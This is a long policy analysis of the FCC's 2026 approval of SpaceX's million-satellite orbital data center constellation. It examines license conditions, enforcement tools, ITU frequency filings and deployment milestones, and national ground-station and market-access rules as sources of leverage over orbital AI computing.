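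SpaceX calculated that its fleet would occupy 0.005 percent of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers, treating each orbital path as a tube one kilometer across. The calculation shows that other satellites would have plenty of room outside the tubes, but it doesn't show that the tubes would be safe. SpaceX's sample layout includes orbits that each hold more than 11,000 satellites. Evenly spaced, the satellites in such an orbit would be about four kilometers apart, a distance each one covers in roughly half a second.

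Viasat warned of radio interference. SpaceX replied that Viasat had wrongly assumed all the satellites would transmit continuously, and that it would use radio only "temporarily and sporadically for troubleshooting" its laser links. WISPA, which represents wireless internet companies, and Cambium, which supplies them, worried about interference with microwave links on the ground that use some of the same frequencies. SpaceX answered that it would stay within existing power limits designed to protect those links. Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in the license that SpaceX gained no right to particular orbits. SpaceX called this a truism and complained that Blue Origin wanted it in only one company's license.

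NASA wanted details of the orbits and the deployment schedule, but did not ask the FCC to refuse the application. It raised concerns about collisions, satellite disposal, and laser beams that might disturb scientific instruments or star trackers, the cameras that spacecraft use to orient themselves. The Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) and comments from DarkSky, a group that campaigns against light pollution, also discussed the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere.

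Astronomers objected to reflected sunlight, heat that infrared telescopes would detect, and stray radio emissions. SpaceX said it would try to keep the satellites fainter than visual magnitude 7, which is barely visible even in the darkest skies. But it called its work on brightness voluntary, and said the FCC had no rules on the subject and no jurisdiction to make any.

SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive the usual processing round, bond and deployment deadlines. It argued that it would not claim protection from interference or exclude anyone else from the frequencies. Only Amazon opposed waiving the processing round and the bond.

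On March 11, while the case was pending, FCC chairman Carr criticized Amazon, one of the objectors, on X. He wrote that the company was about to fall roughly 1,000 satellites short of its own deployment deadline and should concentrate on that instead of filing petitions. SpaceX quoted the post in its reply. The post suggests that the agency had little interest in imposing strict terms, though it doesn't prove that the staff decided the case unfairly.

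### What the FCC decided

On November 25 the Space Bureau approved most of the application and denied the three petitions. The table lists the main terms, as reported by CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, EconoTimes and Canales.

| Subject | Decision |
|---|---|
| Size and orbits | Up to one million satellites in six shells between 500 and 1,002 kilometers |
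| Radio frequencies | 18.8–19.3 GHz from satellite to ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz from ground to satellite |
| Permitted radio use | Backup and emergency telemetry, tracking and command only |
| Interference | SpaceX gets no protection, must coordinate with other operators, and must immediately suspend transmissions that cause documented harmful interference |
| Deadlines, all on November 25 | One satellite by 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full fleet by 2040 |
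| License term | 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working |
| Bond | None |
| Debris plan | Accepted only for altitudes below 600 kilometers |
| Disposal other than by reentry | Decision deferred |
| Reporting | Twice a year |

The last deadline is best understood as a limit on how long SpaceX can hold permission it isn't using, since missing such a deadline usually results in a smaller license. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) instead describes it as a requirement to launch all one million satellites. The schedule has the same intervals as the ITU's deadlines for large constellations and is much easier to meet than the old one under Part 25, which would have required SpaceX to have 500,000 satellites in service by late 2032. SpaceX can now keep the whole authorization without launching anything until 2033,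 so the deadlines give the FCC little leverage before then. The lack of a bond matters less, because $5 million would hardly have influenced a company of SpaceX's size.

Canales, who used to work at Viasat, doubts that Starmind will get beyond a pilot fleet. SpaceX has said that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches annually. By Canales's count, regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year.

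The restriction on the debris plan may be the most important term in the license. The sample layout SpaceX gave the FCC in March contained 998,240 satellites, all at 686 kilometers or higher. The FCC therefore authorized a million satellites but did not accept a debris plan for the altitudes where SpaceX intends to put almost all of them. SpaceX will presumably have to return with a fuller plan before it can build the main fleet. Altitude matters because atmospheric drag brings down a dead satellite from 500 kilometers within several years, while one at 1,000 kilometers can stay up for centuries.

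The FCC also put off deciding on SpaceX's request to leave some dead satellites in higher orbits or in orbit around the Sun instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere, so SpaceX must return to the agency about it. If a satellite lasts five years, as Forethought assumes, a fleet of one million would produce about 200,000 dead satellites a year, or nearly 550 a day. Putting off the decision therefore left the FCC some leverage over the fleet's eventual size.

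The FCC has approved satellites in stages before. In December 2022 it approved 7,500 of the roughly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites SpaceX had requested. In January 2026 it approved another 7,500 and deferred the rest. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* reports that the agency considered the satellites largely unproven in orbit and had safety concerns about higher altitudes. Starmind's satellites were even less proven, yet the FCC approved the full number at once and used the debris and disposal terms to withhold part of its consent.

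The 2022 Starlink license also required SpaceX to stop deploying new satellites if its failed ones would remain in orbit for a combined total of more than 100 years. A condition like that can bind an operator long after the first launch, and the FCC can apply it without proving bad intent.

SpaceX will have little reason to return to the FCC over its computing hardware. If its first satellite starts work in 2027, the license will last until 2042, long enough for about three generations of satellites with five-year lives. The license covers orbits, radio and debris, so SpaceX could probably put faster processors in each generation without new approval, as long as the satellites still met the license's terms. This weakens the idea that replacing satellites will keep bringing operators back to the regulator.

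The approval could still change. The objectors have until late December to ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision, and could then go to court. Their chances look poor, because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected challenges to earlier Starlink approvals in 2022 and 2024.

### What the FCC said was outside its authority

The FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The American Astronomical Society responded that it was "disheartened and dismayed". The FCC had voted shortly before to exempt satellite licensing from environmental review (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). The agency also declined to judge whether orbital data centers could succeed commercially, according to Canales.

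The FCC treated the satellites' AI computing as a reason to grant the license. EconoTimes reports that the agency expected the project to attract investment and support American leadership in AI. Inquisitr quotes the agency's statement that the satellites can "process massive amounts of data to be used back here on Earth". None of the reported conditions restricts what the satellites may compute or who may use them, or requires SpaceX to identify customers or report large training runs.

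The FCC's July decision on Reflect Orbital's Earendil-1 suggests how it might respond if someone asked it to go further. The satellite is to carry an 18-meter steerable mirror, and more than 1,800 public comments raised concerns about the project. The FCC allowed the company to deploy the satellite and operate it using radio frequencies in three bands. It said the mirror was "too attenuated from the Commission's action of approving use of spectrum", as quoted by The Space Review.

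A processor is also equipment attached to a satellite that happens to have a radio, so the same reasoning could put AI training beyond the FCC's reach. But unlike a mirror, a data center is useless unless its results reach customers, often over radio links that the FCC licenses. A future commission that wanted to regulate orbital computing could try to base its authority on that dependence.

The reasoning behind the Earendil-1 approval may not last. The American Astronomical Society argued that the FCC should consider a satellite's whole purpose as long as no other licensing agency can, the American Institute of Physics reported. In August, DarkSky and three other groups asked the commissioners to reverse the approval, according to SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval* (2026). If the commissioners or a court adopted the astronomers' view, opponents of a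 computing satellite could cite it too. So far, the staff has taken the narrow view in both cases.

### Fines, license conditions and revocation

A license condition gives the FCC leverage only if breaking it carries a penalty. For most satellite operators that aren't broadcasters or common carriers, the maximum fine is about $25,000 for each violation or each day it continues, up to roughly $190,000 for a single continuing violation. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue for the money. The FCC might impose a much larger total fine by counting each satellite as a separate violation, but the company would probably challenge that in court.

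The first fine for space debris shows how small these penalties can be. DISH, an American satellite television company, had promised to move its EchoStar-7 satellite 300 kilometers above its working orbit at the end of its life. In February 2022 DISH discovered that the satellite was almost out of propellant, and it raised the satellite only about 122 kilometers. In October 2023 the company admitted liability, accepted a compliance plan and paid $150,000. DISH had taken in about $16.7 billion the year before, so the fine equaled roughly five minutes of revenue. By then the satellite had no fuel left, so DISH could not move it any higher.

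EchoStar, DISH's parent company after a merger, later came under far greater pressure over its licenses. In May 2025 Carr began reviewing whether EchoStar was meeting its construction deadlines and properly using its satellite spectrum. By September EchoStar had agreed to sell frequencies to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion, and Carr moved to end the review. The review wasn't about debris, and EchoStar's heavy debts left it vulnerable. But the episode shows that a regulator can get results by putting valuable licenses in doubt that it couldn't get with a fine.

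The same tactic would be weaker against Starmind because its radio permission is neither exclusive nor protected, so it has almost no resale value. EchoStar, by contrast, held exclusive rights to frequencies that other companies badly wanted. If SpaceX lost the Starmind license, it would miss the permission to deploy satellites.

Missing a deployment deadline can also reduce a company's rights without a long enforcement case. By SpaceX's count, Amazon had launched 180 of its 3,236 licensed satellites by March 2026. It had asked the FCC for more time. Canales says an FCC order in June made Amazon's spectrum rights weaken with each further month of delay. Starmind has no priority in its frequencies, so the FCC could not penalize it that way and would have to cut its number of satellites instead.

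Revocation is the most severe penalty. The Communications Act allows it for false statements, for willful or repeated failure to operate as the license requires, and for violations of the act or the FCC's rules. The FCC must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, where the agency bears the burden of proof. This can deter the FCC from acting even when a competitor demands it. SpaceX complained to the FCC's Enforcement Bureau in June 2021 that Viasat was using frequencies without authorization, and in its March 2026 reply SpaceX was still asking the agency to cancel Viasat's licenses. The complaint may be weak, but by then Viasat had operated under an unresolved threat for nearly five years.

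Conditions that take effect automatically avoid much of this difficulty. A license can require an operator to stop launching after too many failures, or to get approval before moving to a higher orbit. The FCC then only has to withhold consent, and the operator has to justify resuming launches or moving higher.

### How much control a backup radio gives

Starmind's FCC license covers radio equipment that SpaceX intends to use as little as possible. Commands and data normally travel by laser, which the FCC does not license as it does radio. If the FCC ordered SpaceX to switch off Starmind's radios, a working fleet could keep computing and sending results to customers through Starlink.

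Such an order could also make orbit more dangerous. The radio lets SpaceX recover a satellite whose laser link has failed. Without it, the company might be unable to steer that satellite away from a collision or bring it down at the end of its life. An agency that worries about debris would have a strong reason not to issue the order.

The operator of a large fleet probably couldn't avoid the FCC by leaving radios off its satellites. A laser link requires a satellite to point a very narrow beam at a moving target, which it can't do if it is tumbling or has lost track of its orientation. A radio with a broad beam may still reach it. SpaceX has more experience with laser links than any other satellite operator, and it still asked for backup radio. If one satellite in a thousand lost its laser link in a given year, a fleet of one million without radios would have 1,000 satellites that nobody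 could command.

Large operators will therefore probably still want a radio license from some government. That need gives the FCC the most leverage before launch, when it can refuse permission or demand design changes. After launch, an operator's need for radio in emergencies doesn't let the FCC interrupt everyday computing.

The law is unclear on whether SpaceX could keep operating the fleet with its radios off if the FCC revoked its license. The license covers deploying and operating satellites as well as transmitting from them, so the FCC could argue that revoking it would make any further operation unlawful. SpaceX could reply that section 301 prohibits only unlicensed radio, and that a satellite with its radio off doesn't violate it. The FCC has had little reason to test this argument because satellites have almost always depended on radio for their ordinary work.

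The agency has more practical leverage over SpaceX's expansion and its other businesses. SpaceX needs a decision on debris before it can fill the higher orbits, and it needs FCC licenses for Starlink. But threatening Starlink over a dispute about AI would put an internet service with millions of customers at risk. A startup such as Starcloud would be easier to discipline, because doing so wouldn't disrupt a comparable service and the company can't build its planned fleet without the FCC's approval.

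## What an ITU frequency filing does and does not control

An FCC license determines what a satellite may do under American law. But a satellite in low orbit passes over dozens of countries a day, and its signals can interfere with receivers in any of them. Governments manage this interference through the ITU. Starmind carries radio only as a backup, but a government must still file the radio's frequencies with the ITU. Although almost every country belongs to the ITU, its powers fall well short of setting worldwide terms for orbital computing.

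### The ITU licenses no one

The ITU's 194 member states write the Radio Regulations, a treaty that divides the radio spectrum among kinds of service and limits interference between them. They revise it every three or four years at World Radiocommunication Conferences. The *Radio Regulations* (2023) define a frequency assignment as an "authorization given by an administration" for a station to use a frequency. An administration is the government body that acts for a country at the ITU, and only administrations can file there. In the United States, the FCC handles the filings for commercial satellites.

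Article 18 of the Radio Regulations forbids private companies from operating a transmitting station without a license from the government responsible for that station. The ITU's staff do not issue that license or inspect the satellite. If a company transmits without permission, its own government has to stop it under national law.

Some countries write the ITU's technical limits into their own rules, which makes the limits easier to enforce. SpaceX pointed out in its March reply to objectors that section 25.146 of the FCC's rules incorporates the ITU's limits on the strength of a satellite's signal at the ground. A company that exceeded those limits would break an American rule, and the FCC could fine it. Cambium had raised concerns about the combined signals of so many satellites. SpaceX answered that the FCC had rejected the same concern in a 2024 decision about another band.

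### From filing to the Master Register

SatNews (2026) divides the ITU process into advance publication, coordination, notification and recording. For a large fleet in low orbit, it usually works like this:

1. The administration sends the ITU a coordination request, which lists the orbits, the number of satellites, the frequencies, the power levels and the antenna beams. Systems that don't need coordination start with a shorter description, called advance publication information. The date on which the ITU receives a complete filing starts the deadlines and fixes the system's place in the queue.
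2. The Radiocommunication Bureau, which is the ITU's technical staff for radio, checks the filing against the treaty's frequency table and power limits. It identifies countries whose systems the new one might affect, and publishes the results in a circular that appears every two weeks.
3. Those countries have four months to object. In most cases involving low-orbit systems, the ITU treats a country that doesn't reply as unaffected. The administrations then negotiate, with their operators doing much of the technical work. They might agree, for example, that one system will change frequency whenever its satellites line up with the other's. They have no deadline for reaching agreement, and the Bureau can help but cannot impose a settlement.
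4. The administration notifies the Bureau of the system's final characteristics, no more than three years before the frequencies come into use. The Bureau examines them again and checks whether coordination is complete.
5. The Bureau enters the assignment in the Master International Frequency Register, usually called the Master Register. If some countries still haven't agreed, the administration can insist on an entry anyway. The entry then names those countries, and the operator must immediately end any harmful interference to their stations.

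ITU filing forms require detailed information about a satellite's radio equipment, but not about its onboard processors, who rents them or what models they run. A computing satellite and a broadband satellite with the same radio and orbit could have identical filings.

### What a place in the Master Register is worth

An entry with a favorable finding from the Bureau gives the assignment international recognition. Other administrations must take it into account when they authorize their own stations. They must also end harmful interference to it from any of their stations that don't conform to the treaty's frequency table and other rules.

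The recognition that comes from an ITU frequency filing belongs to the state. Rao and Szumilo (2026), in *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit*, describe it as "international recognition against harmful interference, not ownership" and add that national administrations decide which operators may use the assignments. This gives the filing state some leverage, because it could withdraw a valuable assignment from one company and offer it to another.

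An entry doesn't reserve room in low orbit either. Filings list altitudes and inclinations because these affect interference. Another company can put satellites at the same altitude, and the ITU doesn't manage the risk of collision.

An early filing date is useful because later applicants have to coordinate with the systems ahead of them, so the earlier operator can hold out for favorable terms. But the filing doesn't give that operator an exclusive or permanent right. An ITU resolution provides that recording a satellite frequency should not give any country permanent priority or block other countries' systems.

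In many bands, the filing date doesn't determine priority between low-orbit fleets and geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. No. 22.2 of the Radio Regulations prohibits low-orbit systems from causing unacceptable interference to geostationary satellites that provide fixed or broadcasting services. Low-orbit systems generally can't claim protection from those satellites either. In several bands, the ITU sets numerical limits on a fleet's combined signal. A fleet that stays within these limits has met its obligation under No. 22.2, regardless of which system filed first.

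Starmind's two bands, 18.8–19.3 and 28.6–29.1 GHz, are exceptions to No. 22.2. Low-orbit and geostationary systems must coordinate with each other in these bands, so filing dates matter again. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists a wider downlink request, 18.3–19.3 GHz. The FCC approved only the upper half, which kept Starmind out of frequencies where geostationary satellites have the stronger claim.

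No. 4.4 of the Radio Regulations also lets an administration authorize a use that doesn't fit the frequency table or the treaty's other rules, provided the station causes no harmful interference to stations that follow the rules and claims no protection from them. These conditions could ruin a broadband company, because any country with a conforming system could demand that it stop transmitting, and it would have no remedy if other signals drowned out its own. An orbital data center that sends its data by laser would lose much less, since its main risk would be interference when it needed radio to recover a satellite.

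SpaceX accepted similar terms for Starmind, but those terms come from its FCC license rather than from No. 4.4. The treaty permits satellite services like Starmind's backup links in both bands, so the United States can file for them in the ordinary way. SpaceX evidently thinks it can run the fleet without protection from interference. If so, threatening to withhold recognition would give the ITU little leverage.

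### Deadlines for a large fleet

A filing lapses unless the operator brings the frequencies into use within seven years. To do so, the operator of a low-orbit broadband system has to put one working satellite in one of the orbits it filed for and keep it there for 90 days. Until 2019, one satellite could preserve a filing for thousands. That year, member states meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, adopted what the ITU called a "milestone-based approach," set out in Resolution 35. An operator must now deploy 10 percent of its fleet within two years of the end of the seven-year period, 50 percent within five years and all of it within seven.

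Suppose the United States filed for Starmind at the ITU on January 30, 2026, the day SpaceX applied to the FCC. The table compares the resulting ITU deadlines with the FCC's. CircleID lists the FCC deadlines in full, and Neenan confirmed them in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

| Satellites required | ITU deadline, if filed on January 30, 2026 | FCC deadline |
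|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 30, 2033 | November 25, 2033 |
| 100,000 (10 percent) | January 30, 2035 | November 25, 2035 |
| 500,000 (50 percent) | January 30, 2038 | November 25, 2038 |
| 1,000,000 (100 percent) | January 30, 2040 | November 25, 2040 |

The ITU counts its deadlines from the filing and the FCC counts its deadlines from its approval, so in this example SpaceX would have to meet each ITU deadline about ten months before the FCC's. Even if the FCC had waived its own deadlines, as SpaceX asked, the ITU's would still have applied, because a national regulator can't waive them.

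The penalty for missing a Resolution 35 deadline is a smaller filing. An operator that misses the 10 percent step keeps rights for at most ten times the number of satellites it has deployed. The limit is twice the number deployed at the 50 percent step and the number deployed at the final step. If SpaceX had only 20,000 Starmind satellites in orbit in January 2035, the American filing would shrink from one million satellites to 200,000, but none of those in orbit would have to stop working.

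The resolution covers only certain satellite services in listed bands between about 10 and 52 GHz. The list includes both Starmind bands but not the frequencies near 2 GHz that many smaller satellites use for telemetry and commands. A computing fleet that used lasers for data and a 2 GHz radio for emergencies could therefore keep its whole filing valid with a single satellite.

A table that the ITU updated in April 2025 shows how operators have fared so far:

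| Filing | Filing state | Satellites filed for | Counted as deployed | 10 percent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM-1 | Norway | 4,408 | 442 | Met |
| L5 | United Kingdom | 2,692 | 279 | Met |
| 3ECOM-1 | Liechtenstein | 288 | 1 | Missed |
| AST-NG-NC-QV | France | 5,538 | 1 | Due August 2025 |
| GW | China | 864 | None listed | Due January 2028 |

The Starlink filing STEAM-1 needed 441 satellites to pass, and the ITU counted 442, although SpaceX had thousands in orbit by the deadline. The count therefore shows that the filing complied, but not how large the fleet was. 3ECOM-1 missed its 10 percent milestone by a wide margin, yet the table still lists all 288 satellites and notes that a special clause of the resolution applies.

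OneWeb's L5 filing had 50 percent deadlines in January and July 2026, when OneWeb needed 1,346 satellites. With a fleet of about 650, it would keep rights for no more than 1,300. It would lose room to expand but nothing it was using. These deadlines discourage companies from claiming far more spectrum than they need, but they put little pressure on a fleet already in operation.

### When a state ignores the rules

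A country that suffers harmful interference first complains to the administration responsible for the transmitter. That administration has to investigate and end the interference. If that doesn't work, the country can ask the Radiocommunication Bureau for help and then take the matter to the Radio Regulations Board. Member states elect the Board's 12 part-time members. The Board approves the detailed rules that the Bureau applies, hears appeals against the Bureau's decisions and makes recommendations about interference. A state that disagrees with the Board can appeal to the next World Radiocommunication Conference.

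If the Bureau has reliable information that a recorded frequency is not in use, it can ask for evidence and cancel the entry, subject to review by the Board. The Board can extend a deadline in limited cases, such as when a launch failure destroys the satellite that would have met it. But neither body can fine a company, revoke its national license or make it switch off a transmitter.

In 2024 several European countries complained that signals from Russia were disrupting their satellites. Some of the interference had replaced television programs with footage about the war in Ukraine. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board found that the signals appeared to come from ground stations in the Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka areas, and called on Russia to stop any deliberate interference immediately. Russia denied knowing of any interference, and further complaints followed. The Board could not force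 Russia to comply, just as it could not switch off Starlink terminals in Iran after siding with the Iranian government.

Most countries follow ITU rules most of the time because they have their own radio services to protect. That incentive works best when both sides could suffer interference. It would not help a government that objected to an AI model running on another country's satellite, since the satellite could run the model without interfering with anyone's radio services.

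The ITU's constitution also gives member states "entire freedom" over military radio installations, although it asks them to avoid harmful interference as far as possible. A defense ministry with its own computing satellites would therefore face even weaker international constraints than a private company.

### Filings for hundreds of thousands of satellites

In the last week of December 2025, Chinese organizations filed plans at the ITU for about 200,000 satellites. A new radio-spectrum institute based in Xiong'an, near Beijing, filed for two of the systems, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. In 2021 Rwanda had filed for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of a private company, so China's filings were not the largest on record.

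Filing costs very little compared with building a fleet. The ITU charges processing fees and can cancel a filing for nonpayment, but it doesn't require a bond or proof that the applicant can afford the satellites. Governments therefore have good reason to file early and ask for more than they expect to use. An early date improves their position in later negotiations, and they can let the filing shrink if the plans fail.

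Resolution 35 would make it hard to keep the Chinese filings at full size. If their frequencies are in the listed bands, CTC-1 and CTC-2 together will need more than 19,300 satellites in orbit by the end of 2034 to meet the 10 percent step. China's early Qianfan broadband launches carried 18 satellites each. At that rate, the step would take about 1,075 launches, or roughly 120 a year over nine years, compared with China's 68 launches of all kinds in 2024. Larger reusable rockets could make the target easier to reach, but the filings are better evidence of China's interest in low orbit than of what it will build.

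The Chinese filings could still affect American plans. If the United States filed for Starmind at the end of January 2026, the Chinese systems would be about a month ahead in the queue. Wherever the frequencies overlapped, SpaceX might have to plan its backup links around Chinese satellites that nobody had built yet. This would be a greater problem for an operator that wanted to send customers' data by radio.

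ITU records do not readily show how many of these satellites would be data centers, because a filing gives the type of radio service but not the business that uses it. A fleet that sends its traffic through Starlink relies on Starlink's filings for the radio link to the ground, and needs its own filings only for radios on the computing satellites. An estimate of orbital computing capacity based on ITU records could therefore miss a large fleet with little radio equipment, or mistake a broadband fleet for a data center.

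### What the 2027 conference may change

The next World Radiocommunication Conference will run from October 18 to November 12, 2027, in Shanghai. Member states set most of its agenda in 2023, before companies had applied to launch large orbital data centers, and no item concerns computing. Several could still affect how these systems operate:

- Delegates will consider measures against unauthorized ground terminals for low-orbit constellations, and related questions about the areas those constellations serve. Stronger rules could help governments control how orbital services reach their territory.
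- Another item concerns fair access to satellite frequencies between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz. Countries without large fleets want to make sure that early filers don't use up the available capacity.
- The conference may open more frequencies near 1.5 and 2.5 GHz to radio links between satellites. An operator could then send emergency commands through another company's satellites and would need fewer ground stations of its own. The 2023 conference had already allowed similar links in parts of the bands that Starmind uses.
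- Radio astronomers want better protection from the combined emissions of large constellations, especially near observatories in radio quiet zones.
- A standing item lets delegates revise the filing procedures themselves, which could include the rules on coordination and deployment.

Most of the revisions that delegates agreed in December 2023 took effect in January 2025. A similar delay after the Shanghai conference would put new rules in force around the beginning of 2029, when SpaceX may already have its first computing satellites in orbit. Delegates in Shanghai will also propose an agenda for the 2031 conference, so a government that wanted the ITU to study orbital data centers could ask for an item there, though it would have to frame the question in terms of radio.

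### Whether the ITU could regulate computing

The Radio Regulations apply to all stations "whatever their purpose", and their stated aims concern access to frequencies, interference and efficient communication. The ITU requires administrations to frequently check the emissions of stations under their jurisdiction. These checks could show that a satellite was transmitting on the wrong frequency, but not that it was training a prohibited model. Licensing through the ITU therefore does not meet two of the premises for durable leverage, because the law doesn't cover computing and the ITU's monitoring would not detect a breach.

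Member states could try to widen the ITU's mandate. Amending its constitution takes a two-thirds majority of the delegations at a plenipotentiary conference, which normally meets every four years, and states would then have to ratify the change. The United States and China would both have to accept limits on an industry in which they compete. Even if they did, the ITU would rely on each government to enforce the limits against its own companies.

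The ITU could be more useful as a source of early warning. According to the ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, administrations submit information on planned networks through the ITU's filing procedures, and the ITU records the status of their frequency assignments. Filings can precede launch by years, which gives other governments time to ask what a very large fleet is for, though the filing state doesn't have to answer.

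A government that objects to the outcome of an ITU filing has more authority under national law than through the ITU. The ITU's constitution expressly lets states cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to their security or contrary to their laws, but each state must use its own powers over the companies, ground stations and users within its reach.

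## Ground stations and permission to serve a country

A government's power over a foreign satellite service usually rests on three permissions. A ground-station license lets a company exchange signals with satellites from a site in the country. Market access lets a satellite licensed elsewhere serve users there. User-terminal authorization covers the dishes, phones and other equipment that customers use to reach a satellite directly. The same agency often grants all three, sometimes in one document, so people tend to confuse them.

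An operator may need some of these permissions but not others. Suppose a Luxembourg company sends results from its satellites to a ground station in Chile, then on to American customers by undersea cable. It needs permission from Chile but not from the FCC, because it has no radio links to or from American territory. An internet provider that serves a country through a gateway across the border may need market access and terminal authorization there, even though it has no ground station in that country.

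| Permission | Usual holder | What the regulator examines | What withdrawal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-station license | The company that runs the site | Location, frequencies, interference with local radio links and, in some countries, the satellites the site supports | Data and commands passing through that site |
| Market access | The satellite operator or its local subsidiary | Interference, competition, ownership and national security | Lawful satellite service to users in the country |
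| User-terminal authorization | The service provider, for all its terminals, or each user | Equipment standards, frequencies and sometimes location | Lawful use of the terminals |

Countries divide the permissions differently. *Market Access for Satellite Services in the New Space Age* (2026), by Viasat, a Starlink competitor, treats a gateway license as one way of granting market access, alongside landing rights, service licenses and equipment approvals. The United States has also combined ground-station licensing with permission to serve the country, by granting foreign satellites market access through an American ground station's license. In 2025 the FCC proposed ending that practice, according to TLP's *FCC Publishes NPRM Proposing to Modernize Space and Earth Station Licensing Processes* (2025).

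Most ground-station licenses concern radio, but a few governments also ask what the satellites are for. Norway hosts a large station on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago where a 1920 treaty forbids warlike uses. Norwegian rules require the station's operator to seek approval for the satellites it supports, and forbid it to support satellites with a specifically military purpose. Satellite operators accept these rules because a station so far north can contact a satellite in polar orbit on every orbit, about 15 times a day. Most orbital data center plans use dawn-dusk orbits, which are nearly polar.

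New Zealand adopted a broader law in July 2025 that requires government authorization for sites that control spacecraft, receive their data or track objects in orbit. The minister responsible, Judith Collins, said foreign organizations had tried to set up such sites while disguising their military links. Operators have to vet their partners and protect their sites, and a company that breaks the law faces a fine of up to NZ$250,000. The law applies to what a site does, so it should cover laser as well as radio ground stations.

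### The American rules

An American ground-station license specifies the site's frequencies, its power, and the satellites it may communicate with. If other services share the band, the applicant may first have to coordinate with them. The license normally lasts 15 years. For user terminals, the FCC issues blanket licenses that cover many identical devices without listing their locations. In March 2020 it gave SpaceX a blanket license for up to one million Starlink dishes.

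The FCC's 2025 proposal would extend blanket licensing to most ground stations. Certain fixed stations could qualify by certifying that they meet set criteria, according to *FCC Releases Draft Proposal for Sweeping Space Modernization Reforms*. That would save companies time but give the agency fewer chances to examine a particular site or attach special conditions to it.

The rules on market access date from 1997, when the United States and 49 other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) made various commitments to open their satellite markets to foreign competition. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau and Office of International Affairs Seek Comment on Satellite Market* (2026), the agency presumes that entry is in the public interest if a WTO member licensed the satellite and the service falls under the American commitments. An opponent can try to rebut the presumption by showing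 that entry would harm competition. The FCC can attach conditions to prevent such harm or, in exceptional cases, refuse entry.

Other foreign satellites must pass a reciprocity test called ECO-SAT. The applicant must show that American-licensed satellites have effective opportunities to offer similar services in the country that licensed its satellite and in every country where communications with the American ground station begin or end. In both cases the FCC also considers spectrum, national security, law enforcement, foreign policy and trade. About a quarter of the more than 200 satellite systems it has approved hold foreign licenses, most often British ones.

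The FCC often refers applicants with significant foreign ownership to a group of security agencies called Team Telecom. These agencies can ask a company for binding commitments about where it stores data and who can access its equipment. In October 2021, on their recommendation, the FCC revoked the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary to provide telephone and data services and gave it 60 days to stop. This shows that the United States will remove a foreign company from its communications market on security grounds, although the case did not involve satellites.

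The FCC has to follow much the same process to revoke a ground-station license as to revoke a satellite license. A foreign satellite has no FCC license to revoke, so the FCC would instead withdraw permission for American stations and terminals to communicate with it. The satellite could keep operating elsewhere under its own government's license.

### India's terms for Starlink

India imposes much more demanding conditions on satellite internet. Its Department of Telecommunications licenses the service, and a separate agency, IN-SPACe, approves the foreign satellites that provide it. In 2021 Starlink took deposits from Indian customers before it had a license. In November of that year, the department told Starlink to stop and warned the public not to subscribe. Starlink refunded the deposits.

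In May 2025 the department added about 30 security conditions for satellite services. The main ones require an operator to do the following:

- route Indian users' traffic through gateways in India, each of which needs security clearance
- let Indian agencies intercept communications, and block websites when ordered to
- refrain from copying or decrypting Indian users' data outside the country
- report the location of any terminal on request, and refuse service to unregistered terminals
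- cut off a person, group or area during hostilities or a national emergency
- allow special monitoring within 50 kilometers of India's land borders

Starlink accepted the conditions and received its license in June 2025. In July, IN-SPACe approved its first-generation satellites for five years, so the company will have to seek approval again by 2030. In late October, Starlink began security demonstrations on temporarily assigned frequencies. At the start of 2026, thousands of its satellites were passing over India, one of the world's largest potential markets, but the company had still not opened for business there because it was waiting for security clearance and for the government to set a price for spectrum.

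India's terms are closer to regulation of computing than anything reported in the FCC's Starmind license, because they control where an operator may process data. The department wrote the ban on decrypting data outside India with foreign ground facilities in mind. But a satellite is also outside India, so the ban, read literally, could stop Starlink from passing a customer's request directly to a computer in orbit.

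### Who has this power and what it can deny

Any country with territory and a regulator can refuse a ground station or a foreign service, even if it has no rockets or satellites. Its bargaining power depends on how much the operator wants its customers or its sites. The FCC's notice describes several ways governments use this leverage. Gulf states usually give telecommunications licenses only to locally registered companies, Brazil charges foreign operators higher annual fees for landing rights, and other countries require domestic ownership or a local partner. China keeps its market almost closed. Rao and Szumilo report that Chinese law caps foreign ownership of basic telecommunications companies at 49 percent, but that no company with foreign investment has won approval.

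Interest in stricter control is growing. Viasat reports that 52 countries at a 2025 ITU development conference asked for measures to support consultation and consent before low-orbit services start operating over a country. Viasat wants governments to review these services thoroughly at the market-access stage, which it calls one of the rare chances to impose terms. Viasat would benefit if governments imposed such terms on Starlink, but it is correct that the ITU will not impose them on governments' behalf.

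Brazil, which had never put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket, showed in 2024 that market access can give a government leverage over matters unrelated to radio. On August 30 a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, ordered internet providers to block the social network X, owned by Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. The judge had also frozen Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to secure payment of X's fines. Starlink told the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, that it would not block X until its accounts were unfrozen. An Anatel official then said that the company could lose its license and that the agency could seize equipment at its 23 Brazilian ground stations. On September 3 Starlink agreed to block X, though it still called the freeze illegal.

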